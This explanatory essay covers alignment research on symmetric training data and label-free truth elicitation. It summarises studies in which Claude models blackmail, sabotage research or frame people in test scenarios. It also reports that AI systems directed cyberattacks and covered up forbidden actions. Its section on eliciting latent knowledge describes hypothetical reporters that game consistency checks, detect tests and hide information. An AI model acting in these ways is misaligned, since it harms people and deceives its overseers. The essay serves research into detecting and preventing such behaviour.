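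Some evidence suggests that tone alone is a poor measure of whether a model treats political parties equally. *Polistemics* (2026) measured how well models explained the positions of several German parties. With good source material, every party's scores were between 94% and 99%. When the material was missing or vague, gaps appeared between parties, reaching 28 percentage points in one case. These gaps came mainly from differences in accuracy and in how well the models expressed uncertainty, and hardly at all from biased wording.

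## Moral dilemmas told from different sides

Political requests are hard to mirror because people disagree about which topics deserve the same treatment. Moral dilemmas raise a similar problem, because someone has to decide which details can change without affecting the verdict.

Suppose Ruth manages an office where Tom is a trainee. She rides his bicycle to a meeting without asking, and he has to walk home. Most people would say this was wrong, but not very wrong. The verdict should be the same whether Tom or Ruth tells the story, whatever their names are, and whether the account begins with the meeting or with Tom's walk home. These changes are symmetries as long as every version states the same facts.

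Other small changes should alter the verdict. If Tom had told his colleagues to use the bicycle whenever they liked, Ruth would have done nothing wrong. If the bicycle were Ruth's own, she could ride it when she pleased, unless she had promised it to Tom for that afternoon. Who bears the harm also matters. Riding with faulty brakes mainly endangers the rider on an empty road, but it endangers other people in a crowded market.

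The ETHICS data set, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, includes near-identical scenarios with different correct answers. For *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), Liga, Yu and Magnini wrote pairs of phrases that differ by only one to three tokens, such as comforting a crying child and mocking one. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing what each was meant to show. At least four agreed with the intended reading on 80 of the 89 pairs written to differ in a moral standard such as harm, consent or honesty, so people can agree on many simple sensitivity pairs.

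### How often the telling changes the verdict

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested which changes to a post affect a model's verdict. They collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B) blamed the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote each post in 11 ways, and the four models made 129,156 further judgments. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and found that all kept the central conflict. The table shows how often some of the changes flipped the verdict.

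| Change to the post | Verdicts that flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| Change a trivial detail | 6.9 |
| Remove one sentence | 7.9 |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | 8.1 |
| Add that everyone says the narrator did the right thing | 9.1 |
| Have the narrator claim to be in the right | 11.0 |
| Add that most people say the narrator overreacted | 11.6 |
| Have the narrator admit to a pattern of such behaviour | 12.1 |
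| Keep the first person but drop the forum's jargon | 21.3 |
| Retell the story in the third person | 27.3 |

When a model judged an unchanged post three times, its verdicts differed for 8.3% of posts on average. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore regard the effect of the first three changes as mostly noise. But a single new verdict differs from the majority of three less often than the three differ among themselves, so these changes probably had a small effect beyond the noise.

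The two changes of perspective had a much larger effect, but neither told the story from the other person's side. The third-person version calls the narrator "the main person" and keeps that person's account. The first-person version changes even less, turning "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" into "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" The models also received instructions adapted to each format, so some of the flips may come from the new instructions or from the text no longer looking like a forum post. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a change of perspective can affect how much control people seem to have or how clear their intentions are, which can matter morally.

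Changing only the instructions had about as much effect as changing the perspective. On 100 unchanged posts, asking for an explanation before the verdict flipped 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the model, flipped 22.5%. Giving the models no instructions flipped 55%. This figure is less reliable because another model had to infer each verdict from free-form advice, and two people doing the same task agreed only 66% of the time.

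Most flips happened in unclear cases. Verdicts against the other party flipped 8.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% for verdicts that blamed nobody. In one such case, the narrator questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine made her anxious. When the closing question was changed to "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator, so they were not simply siding with the narrator.

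These models are well over a year old, and newer ones may be steadier. The rewritten posts also can't show whether a model sides with whoever tells the story, because the narrator's side of the conflict never changes. ELEPHANT, Cheng and colleagues' benchmark of everyday advice posts, tests this by presenting conflicts from both sides, and models supported both sides in nearly half of the forum cases. The correct answer to "Was I wrong?" is equivariant, so if Ruth hears "yes", Tom should hear "no" when he asks about his own part. A model that reassures both of them by answering "no" each time contradicts itself.

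### A small set of paired cases

We can turn the bicycle dilemma into a small data set by asking the same question about every version: "Was it wrong to take the bicycle?" The right answer stays the same when the narrator changes. Suppose the makers start with two stories, both told by Tom. In the first, Ruth takes his bicycle without permission, which is wrong. In the second, Tom takes Ruth's bicycle after she has offered it to everyone in the office, which is fine.

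At least three rules fit both stories: "side with the narrator", "side with the weaker party" and "judge the act", which here means checking whether the owner gave permission. The table shows each rule's answer for these two stories and three others. "Judge the act" gives the answer the makers want in all five.

| Case | What happened | Narrator | Permission | "Side with the narrator" | "Side with the weaker party" | "Judge the act" |
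|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth took Tom's bicycle | Tom | no | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 2 | Tom took Ruth's bicycle | Tom | yes | fine | fine | fine |
| 3 | Ruth took Tom's bicycle | Ruth | no | fine | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | Tom took Ruth's bicycle | Ruth | no | wrong | fine | wrong |
| 5 | Ruth took Tom's bicycle | Tom | yes | wrong | wrong | fine |

Cases 1 and 3 form an invariance pair that differs only in the narrator, so it rules out "side with the narrator" but not "side with the weaker party". Cases 1 and 4 form another invariance pair, both told by the owner but with the manager and the trainee swapped, which rules out "side with the weaker party" but not "side with the narrator". Cases 1 and 5 form a sensitivity pair that differs only in permission, and it rules out both proxies.

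The sensitivity pair is not enough on its own, because mixed rules can also fit it. Cases 1, 2 and 5 all fit the rule "taking without permission is wrong, unless the taker tells the story". Case 3 excludes that exception, and case 4 excludes a similar one for trainees. Three yes/no features give eight possible cases. The five in the table leave three answers open, so 2³ = 8 rules still fit. One of them excuses a taker who is both the trainee and the narrator. A good test would have Tom tell how he took Ruth's bicycle without permission, because both proxies would then favour Tom.

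Even with all eight cases, a model could still learn proxies that involve other features. In this data, the taker is in the right whenever the story mentions permission, so a model could learn to look for that word. Adding a version in which Ruth asks for permission and Tom refuses would exclude that rule.

The makers must also decide whether rank is irrelevant. Suppose Ruth asks to borrow the bicycle just before Tom's performance review. He may feel unable to refuse, so his "yes" counts for less than hers would if their places were reversed. Swapping the ranks is then an asymmetric counterfactual, like the insults in the toxicity data. Case 5 avoids this problem if Tom has offered the bicycle to everyone without being asked. Some people would also judge a manager more harshly than a trainee for the same act. If the makers agree, they need a different intended rule, and the answers to some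 cases may change.

### Training on dilemmas

No published study seems to have trained a model on symmetric moral pairs like these and then tested whether it learned the intended principle. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), from Google DeepMind, comes closest because it trains on dilemmas and tests two of the symmetries. Its 156 dilemmas come from classic novels, and a logic solver checked that no action could satisfy both of the conflicting duties. A small model, Gemma 4 4B, wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. It then compared the arguments in pairs, and reinforcement learning rewarded those it judged better.

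| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Model sides with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Model accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The trained model was much less sensitive to the order of the options, but it sided with both narrators in a dispute about as often as before. This is what one would expect from the training. The model was rewarded for arguing well, and no example showed the same dispute from both sides, so siding with the narrator was never penalized.

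The model's improvement with the order of options did not even extend to another task. When it judged which of two arguments was better, its preference changed with their order in 29.9% of pairs before training and 38.5% after. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained each version of the model only once, so the figures may vary between runs. But their results are a good reason to test each symmetry separately.

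Earlier work suggests that training on moral labels mainly helps with familiar situations. In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained BERT to recognise which moral concern a situation involves. For example, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" both fall under authority, although they have little else in common. On one data set, accuracy on new situations did not improve as the training set grew from 1,000 to 210,000 examples. When BERT learned to tell positive from negative text instead, accuracy kept rising towards 100%.

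Liu and colleagues conclude that a model handles a new moral situation well only if it has trained on similar ones. This resembles the kernel theory for rotated digits, in which a model extends what it learned to inputs it already represents as similar. But they tested BERT, which is small and old, and inconsistent labels could also have limited its accuracy.

Larger models may start with more useful representations. Liga and colleagues studied 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and found that the attention heads behind moral verdicts contributed about equally to judgments of rudeness, imprudence and poor reasoning. Switching off these heads removed 37% to 39% of the difference between the models' responses to acceptable and unacceptable ETHICS scenarios, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads. Shared heads might help a lesson about permission carry over from bicycles to secrets,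 but they might also spread it to etiquette, where the developers did not intend it to apply. The study did not train the models on moral pairs, so it did not test either effect.

Liga and colleagues also found that many internal features that seemed to represent morality responded mostly to the word "morally". People who build paired data should therefore vary how they ask for the verdict.

### Training on reasons

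Anthropic has studied a different kind of moral training, which teaches the model why an action is right or wrong. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) tested Claude in fictional dilemmas where it works as an agent and can pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average.

The researchers first generated dilemmas similar to the test and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of its own responses in which it did not misbehave. In another version, they told the model to consider its ethical obligations while writing the responses, then removed this instruction before training. These responses included more reasoning about why the model should behave well.

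The third kind of data was conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude drafted a reply, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

| Training data | Size (million tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test (%) |
|---|---|---|
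| None | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 | 15 |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | 30 | about 3 |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users | 3 | about 1 |

Advice data with about a twenty-eighth as much text worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas similar to the test. The model trained on advice also did best in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations, while training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour there. Anthropic's released models followed the same pattern, although they differ in many other ways. Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

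In the advice experiment, the user faces a dilemma in training and the model faces one in the test. Learning about other people's choices evidently affected the model's own choices. But Kutasov and colleagues did not compare the same dilemma in both roles, so they did not test whether the model applies the same standard to itself and to others.

Without the final rewriting step, the advice data reduced misbehaviour only to 19%. This suggests that training on advice to users does not help much unless the replies are good. But rewriting may have improved the replies in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of giving reasons.

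Including reasons in the responses could help because the model then has to predict the intended rule too. A response that avoids blackmail fits both "do not coerce people" and "ignore private information in emails". If the response also explains that coercion is wrong, a model that has learned only to ignore private information will predict the explanation badly. Copying complex sentences may have helped the grammar models in the same way, by making them track sentence structure.

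Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers suspected that earlier training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a test scenario had another name. This was also a failed symmetry, since changing the AI's name should make no moral difference.

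Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. This is weak evidence of good values in Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, because both were trained on similar dilemmas. The later models were not, so their scores are more informative.

An experiment with cheese shows more directly that the reasons given for preferences can determine which of several competing rules a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie, by a concern for affordability. They trained another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a fondness for American culture. They then trained both copies on the same statements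 of those preferences. The first copy came to prefer affordable options in art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

The method also worked in dilemmas like those in Anthropic's blackmail test. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 32B on documents explaining its guidelines and then on example conversations, which reduced misbehaviour from 68% to 5%. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, reduced it only to 48%. On another model, Qwen3 32B, training without the documents caught up when it used many more conversations. The documents state the intended value outright, so developers do not have to list the proxies, but they must know what they want and be able to explain it.

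### The case for broader data

Seth Herd argues in *Broadening the training set for alignment* that developers should train models on a wider range of decisions and contexts. As an analogy, Herd describes a neural network trained to recognise forks with three to five tines, which may fail on one with six. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below in strange light, is even harder because it differs from the training data in several ways at once.

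Herd recommends thinking carefully about the right answer to edge cases before adding them, and varying details that should not matter. For an AI system, an edge case might be a user who argues convincingly that the model should help copy itself out of its developer's control. The irrelevant details could include the setting and the length of the conversation. In the bicycle data, permission given under pressure would be an edge case, while the type of object and the office setting could vary.

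Kutasov and colleagues provide some evidence for varying the context. They took training conversations in which users made harmful requests and, without changing the requests, added more varied system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model did not need. Reinforcement learning on a mix that included these conversations reduced misbehaviour in the agent dilemmas somewhat faster. But some of the new system prompts were written to make the harmful request seem acceptable, so not all of the added variation was irrelevant.

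Herd acknowledges that broader data also has a risk. Suppose developers train a model to seek power in most tasks and then add examples in which it concludes that it would never seek power. A model that reasons well might notice the conflict and reject the conclusion. Herd presents the proposal as part of a solution and says little research has tested it directly.

Recent experience at Anthropic supports the worry about narrow training. In December 2026, seven months after the results on teaching reasons, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and had tried to cover up forbidden actions. These reports are compatible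 with the earlier results, because training on reasons can generalize further than training on similar dilemmas and still not reach every situation that matters.

An experiment with moral pairs could measure how far the training generalizes by using test cases that are less and less like the training data. For a model trained on the bicycle cases, a similar test would be about a borrowed car, and a less similar one about a secret that someone shares without permission. In the least similar test, the model would work as an agent with access to a colleague's private files, without being asked for a moral verdict.

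## Statements and their negations: looking for honest answers without labels

Every pair in the bicycle data requires someone to know the verdict. Nobody knows the verdict for some questions, such as whether a long, unfamiliar proof is correct. Developers could train a model on people's best guesses, but it might then learn to reproduce people's mistakes. They could instead use relations that must hold between answers even when nobody knows the answers. If "the proof is correct" is true, then "the proof is not correct" is false. Replacing a statement with its negation should therefore change the model's probability from p to 1 − p, which is a case of equivariance.

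### Fitting a probe to pairs of statements

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for answers with this property inside a language model. CCS turns each yes/no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻). It runs the language model on each statement and records the model's internal activity at the last token. It then trains a probe, a small linear classifier that converts this activity into a probability p that the statement is true. The language model does not change.

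The most obvious difference between the two statements is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, CCS subtracts the average activity of all the "Yes" statements from each of them, and does the same for the "No" statements. The probe then minimises the average over all questions of

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by answering 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises any pair in which neither probability is close to 0. For the question about cats, four possible probes would have these losses:

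| p("Yes") | p("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The probe in the last row is confidently wrong about cats and has the lowest loss. Reversing all of a probe's answers doesn't change the first term of the loss and changes the second only a little, so someone has to decide which of its two answers means "yes". Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, which uses a little information from the labels. They also describe a way to avoid using the labels in principle.

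CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly averaged 67.2%, after correcting for their tendency to favour one answer, and a probe trained on the correct answers averaged 83.7%. Starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions lowered one model's direct accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%. The model's internal activity evidently contained information that was missing from its answers.

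### Every yes/no feature fits equally well

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to satisfy these conditions. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes/no feature of the questions does. Let h(q) be any such feature, with a value of 1 or 0 for each question q. A probe with p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q) has a loss of

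[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + min{h, 1 − h}² = 0

Suppose the task is to say whether film reviews are positive or negative, and a random half of the prompts contain the word "Banana" while the rest contain "Shed". Both statements in a pair contain the same word, but a probe can combine that word with each statement's verdict. It could assign "positive" a probability of 1 and "negative" 0 after "Banana", and do the reverse after "Shed". Its loss would be zero even though it ignored the reviews.

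Requiring a statement and its negation to have opposite labels still leaves every set of answers possible. Ten yes-or-no questions give 20 statements, which someone could label true or false in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million. The requirement reduces these to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, one for each possible set of answers. Like the change of length in the essay example, this symmetry removes only the rules that break it.

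Farquhar and colleagues also proved that for any probe and any set of answers, some other probe gives those answers with the same loss. This result uses a corrected loss that treats the two statements alike. The theorems do not guarantee that a linear probe can express every such feature, or that training would find it. That depends on inductive bias, so the researchers also ran experiments.

### Inserted words and Alice's opinion

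They first added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and trained 50 probes on the activity of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The probes differed only in their random starting values. CCS had recovered the sentiment of the reviews well on the original prompts, but on the altered ones its accuracy at recovering sentiment fell to about 50%, or chance. Many of the probes identified the inserted word perfectly instead.

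Next, they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, such as "Alice thinks it is positive", again at random. The probes accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the sentiment. However, the prompt also said that Alice was an expert and that everyone copied her answers, so her opinion would help a model predict how the text continues. A model trained to follow instructions showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

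In a subtler test, the prompt never stated Alice's opinion on the question at hand. It showed her classifying short texts by topic, which she did correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues caution that a probe may not be tracking the character's beliefs. In the test with explicit opinions, for example, it could simply detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

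They also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the activity varies most, without using consistency. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracies would predict. This suggests that CCS mostly finds the most prominent feature, and that using it to find truth requires assuming that truth is that feature. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove distracting features by sorting the pairs into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, but the most prominent feature that remains may not be truth either.

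### What the model knows and what people would believe

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that more elaborate consistency conditions would solve this. A model that predicts human writing benefits from representing what various people believe, and those beliefs can be consistent too. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) had described a similar difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which concerns how to get a model to report the information it has when nobody can check its answers.

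In their example, an AI system guards a diamond. It predicts what a camera will show after each possible series of actions, and picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave a fake image in front of the camera. To predict that video, the system must in some sense represent the theft. Its developers therefore train a reporter, an added part of the model that answers questions using the system's internal state. They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, and at least two rules fit those cases:

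| What happens | What the camera shows | "Report what the model knows" | "Report what a person would believe" | Where such cases appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | diamond | safe | safe | training |
| A thief takes it openly | empty stand | stolen | stolen | training |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake image | diamond | stolen | safe | only after training |

Christiano and colleagues call the first rule the direct translator and the second the human simulator. If people mislabel some examples, the human simulator fits the data better. Even if every label is correct, the human simulator may be simpler to learn, because its complexity depends on how people think, while the direct translator may grow more complicated as the system's picture of the world becomes larger and stranger.

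Consistency checks looked promising because a human simulator handles each case separately. For example, people could compare a reporter's answers about two nearly identical break-ins, one with obvious tampering and one with well-hidden tampering. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the first is probably describing what people can see.

Christiano and colleagues also give a statistical version. Suppose an action makes camera tampering 49% likely, but people think it makes tampering only 1% likely. The diamond has a 1% chance of being safe, independently of any tampering, so it looks safe in about half of all cases. When it does, a person finds tampering and a safe diamond equally likely explanations. A human simulator would therefore report tampering in about 25% of all cases and a safe diamond in about 25%. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases,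 but the simulator would give both in under 1%, because one explanation makes the other unnecessary. Training could penalise this pattern, which the direct translator's answers would not show.

The counterexample is a reporter that learns to pass the checks. It could start from what a person would believe, look for correlations that the checks would flag, and adjust its answers to remove them. This takes extra computation, and Christiano and colleagues admit that their argument is far from conclusive. They leave open whether some check would make honest answers the easiest to produce.

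### The prize entries

The Alignment Research Center, where the three worked, then offered prizes for new ideas in early 2022. Its *ELK prize results* describes the 197 proposals received and gives a counterexample to each main type. Several proposals were symmetry or sensitivity conditions under other names.

One proposal was to reward a reporter whose answers vary with what is really happening. If two break-ins produce the same video but the diamond is stolen in only one, a human simulator gives the same answer for both. But a reporter could get the reward by using the system's internal state to pick a random story that fits the video.

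Another proposal was to penalise large changes in the answer after small changes in the situation. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, until it goes up between two frames. A human simulator's answer then jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing has changed. But it is hard to measure how much has changed. If the system stores facts as sentences, inserting "not" changes its internal state only slightly even though the facts change a lot, so the honest reporter may be the one whose answers jump.

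Other entries rewarded a reporter whose answers were useful to a second AI. The reporter could pass hidden information to that AI through arbitrary answers, so some of these entries added consistency conditions. A reporter could still hide information in answers the conditions don't constrain, such as those about what is happening on the far side of the moon.

The most elaborate test altered the system's internal state until the reporter changed one answer, recomputed everything that depended on the change, and checked whether the reporter's other answers still made sense. A dishonest reporter could still pass every check. It could monitor one part of the internal state for signs of such a test and, when it found them, treat the alteration as a coded description of a hypothetical situation and answer as a person imagining that situation would.

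The Alignment Research Center also rejected the idea of training several reporters and keeping those that agree, because human simulators agree with one another too. All these counterexamples are hypothetical, and most assume that simulating a person is much simpler or faster than translating. Relying on consistency checks therefore requires the opposite assumption, that honest reporting is the simplest or fastest way to pass them.

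### Labels that predict one another

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) add a condition that links different questions. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a whole dataset and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. For a set D of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ, it tries to maximise

U(D) = α Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

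where α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum measures mutual predictability, or how confidently the model could guess each label from the rest.

Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and a similar pair about cheating on software tests and writing correct code. There are 16 ways to label them, and four remain if exactly one statement in each pair is true. The model's probabilities then rank these four. With probabilities chosen only for illustration, the ranking could look like this:

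| What the labels call more harmless | Probability of each label, given the others | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| Lying and cheating | 0.6 | −2.0 |
| One good act and one bad one (two labellings) | 0.3 | −4.8 |

The mixed labellings do badly because they match no concept the model has learned. Unlike CCS, the method should also favour the correct labelling over the one with true and false swapped, because the pretrained model already associates "harmless" with honesty.

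No computer could try every labelling of a large dataset, so ICM starts by giving about eight examples random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. ICM keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, which helps it recover from a poor start.

The table compares the percentage of correct answers for three methods. The reference labels are the benchmark's correct answers for the first two tasks and one crowd worker's judgments for the third.

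| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

ICM was also about 80% accurate at identifying whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, compared with 60% for people. Wen and colleagues then used a version of the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another reward model scored this assistant as highly on average as one trained with human labels, with higher scores in chat and safety and lower ones in maths and coding.

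Mutual predictability accounted for most of ICM's performance. Removing the logical checks made the results only moderately worse on the misconceptions task, but on the third task, ICM almost always gave every example the same label without them. The checks Wen and colleagues used only compare pairs of answers, and AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* notes that nobody knows whether consistency within any fixed-size set of questions is enough to make all of a model's answers consistent.

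The method works only when the intended concept is already salient in the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues showed this by testing ICM on pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, and it did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats the pretrained model as a prior over behaviour and proves a related result, that this kind of training succeeds when the prior is close to the process that produced the correct data.

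"What most people believe" is also a natural concept for a model trained on human text, so ICM could learn the human simulator. Its score on common misconceptions is encouraging, since it did not simply repeat popular errors. But people have already identified those errors, and the model's training data probably included the corrections. ICM could still repeat errors that nobody has noticed.

The same difficulty affects values. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to moral judgments in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*. On two benchmarks, including the ETHICS data set, models fine-tuned on ICM's labels did as well as or better than models fine-tuned on human labels. But people decided the correct answers in those benchmarks, so a high score doesn't show whether a model learned to judge what is right or to predict what people would call right.

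### Harder tests

Simpler methods can get similar results. In *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared several such methods with training on correct labels. The results were close with about 2,000 training examples, but training on correct labels worked better with about 30,000, probably because that much data teaches a model new things as well as bringing out what it already knows.

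One of these methods, bootstrapped prompting, has the model label examples, puts those labels in the prompt and repeats the process. Its labels are about as accurate as ICM's and take much less computation to produce. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested it alongside CCS and other methods in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, but did not test ICM or any fine-tuning.

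They first repeated the Alice experiment with maths solutions. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution, most methods lost over 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Prominent distractions therefore seem to reduce accuracy the most. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, most methods produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their factual accuracy.

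Unbalanced data caused other failures. Canavan and colleagues trained the methods on computer commands of which 99% or 100% were safe, then measured how often each ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one. Guessing would give 50%, and no method that used this data exceeded 75%. A probe trained on labeled examples of a much easier task, comparing numbers, reached 87% with the larger of two models but only 67% with the smaller.

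The methods also assigned about as much confidence to their answers on political value judgments, which had no correct answer, as to their answers on maths. Combining several probes or adding labels from easier tasks only partly helped. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in practice, because developers would use these methods where they have no labels to check the results against.

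### Using a symmetry to fill in what the evaluator cannot see

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) still use human feedback, but they also model what the person giving it believes. They cite an earlier experiment in which people praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Someone who knew what those people believed could conclude that they valued grasping, and reward actual grasping instead.

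In the worked example, a hand and a button start in opposite corners of a two-by-two grid. The hand can move or press, and the evaluator wants it to press when it is on the button. The evaluator watches from below, so they can see each object's column and when the hand presses, but not which row each object is in.

Lang and Forré assume that only pressing can earn a reward, and that rotating or reflecting the grid never changes the reward. The 16 possible positions then fall into three orbits, with the hand on the button, next to it or diagonally opposite. Call the rewards for pressing in each b, a and d. If the evaluator considers every sequence of moves that fits the view equally likely, three observations are enough to find all three:

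| What the evaluator sees | Expected reward | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|
| Different columns, three presses | 3d | 0 |
| Different columns, one hidden move, two presses | 2(a/3 + 2d/3) | 0 |
| Different columns, one hidden move, a move into the button's column, one press | b/3 + 2a/3 | 1/3 |

The thirds arise because only one of the three possible hidden moves takes the hand into the button's row. The first score gives d = 0, the second then gives a = 0, and the third gives b = 1. These values are the intended reward, even though the evaluator never saw for certain that the hand was on the button.

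Without the symmetry, other reward rules also fit the scores. For example, if two positions next to the button are mirror images from top to bottom, a rule could add 1 to the reward for pressing in one and subtract 1 in the other. The two positions are equally likely to the evaluator, so the changes cancel out and the rule fits every score equally well. The symmetry excludes this rule by giving both positions the same reward. Pairing a statement with its negation could not do the same for truth, because it never links the answer to one question with the answer to another.

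The method also requires a good model of the evaluator's beliefs. This model can be inexact, but it must represent every combination of rewards and scores that the true one allows, and it must leave no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest building one from a large pretrained model but have not tried it. The symmetry has to come from outside the feedback, because the scores could be exactly the same if pressing in the top row were really better than pressing in the bottom row by the same amount in every matching position. The method would then infer the wrong reward.
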